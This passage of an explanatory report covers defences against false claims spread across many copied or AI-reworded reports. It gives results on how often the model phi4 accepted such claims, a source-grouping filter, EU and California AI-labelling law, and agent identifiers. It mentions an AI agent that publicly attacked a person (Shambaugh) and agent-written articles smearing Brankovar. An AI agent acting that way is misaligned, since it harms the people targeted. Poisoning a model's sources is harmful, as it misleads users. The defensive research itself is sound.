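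A developer could trace reports to their origin before a model sees them. Metales and colleagues grouped reports that seemed to copy one another and showed the judging model only the earliest in each group. They tested this on 15,084 real news articles with inserted claims. Without grouping, phi4 accepted 57 to 67 percent of the false claims. With grouping, it accepted 9 percent when the false reports were copies, 14 percent when a model had reworded them, and 34 percent when the rewording also added invented details. Grouping reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims by only 2.4 percentage points.

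The researchers treated a report as a reworded copy if at least 60 percent of its names, dates, numbers and quotations also appeared in an earlier report. This test caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17 percent of the reports that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details. The test would therefore probably count the local newspaper's article about Brankovar as a second source.

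Requiring two independent sources, with no model to judge the claim, did badly. The researchers' basic copy detector recognised 92 percent of lightly edited copies. If someone publishes ten, the chance that it misses at least one is:

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57

Each copy that the rule fails to detect counts as a new source, so publishing more copies of a false claim makes it more likely to be accepted. In the simulation, the rule also rejected half of the true claims because only one source had reported them. True claims about private people usually have only one source, as with Brankovar's opening hours, which appear on one page.

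These methods seem more promising for search than for training. When a chatbot retrieves four articles, a label can show that they share one origin. But when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents with explicit warnings, it still treated the plausible false claims as true. For training, dropping the copies is probably safer than labelling them. That would still leave Rathbun's original article and the claims of people or agents who coordinate without copying one another. Metales and colleagues call that problem unsolved.

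### Legal duties to mark AI text

Filters would work better if AI-written text came with a reliable mark. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that machines can detect it. It also requires organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to tell readers that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

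The duty to tell readers has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, so there has been almost no time to see whether companies comply. By 2 February 2027, providers must also make their watermark detection systems work together.

A voluntary code explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. According to CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, the code's two main techniques are signed metadata and hidden watermarks. Neither is reliable for text. According to Mondaq, an earlier draft let companies keep a log or digital fingerprints of their text output and check later whether a passage matches. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the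 news industry, expects companies that sign the code to offer the public free tools to check for their marks. A developer could use these tools on a corpus, but would have to run billions of pages through each company's checker.

The rules have large gaps for a case like Brankovar's. A dispute over one customer's atlas may not be a matter of public interest, and the Act's duties for users do not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's guidelines of 20 July exempt short outputs from machine-readable marking, which could exempt many comments. A blog host that only distributes what others post does not have to label it. Rathbun's article appeared before the rules applied, and its website already described the author as an AI agent.

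California's AI Transparency Act, whose start date the state moved to 2 August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio. It doesn't cover text, so it would not affect an agent's article.

### Identifying agents and their operators

Shambaugh knew that an AI agent had attacked him, but he didn't know who was running it. The new European guidelines partly address this problem, because an agent that interacts directly with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. It must repeat this at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. However, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the interaction has to take place in real time or close to it. A conversation under a pull request might qualify, but a blog post probably would not.

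Chan and colleagues, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), discuss monitoring, activity logs and identifiers that let other people and programs recognise an agent. A platform such as GitHub could require each agent to sign its posts with a registered key and keep the operator's name on file. Shambaugh could then have reported the article to someone accountable, perhaps without subpoenas to two companies. The operator could stay anonymous to the public, but the platform would have to decide when to release the name.

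Signing a post wouldn't make it more accurate, and a malicious operator could run an unregistered agent and present it as a person. A crawler would also have to store the identifier with the text, which ordinary extraction does not do.

If crawlers stored operator identifiers, they could help developers detect coordinated claims, which copy detection misses. Five agents that write separate accounts of Brankovar's supposed dishonesty look like five sources. If all five posts carried the same operator's identifier, a developer could count them as one source.
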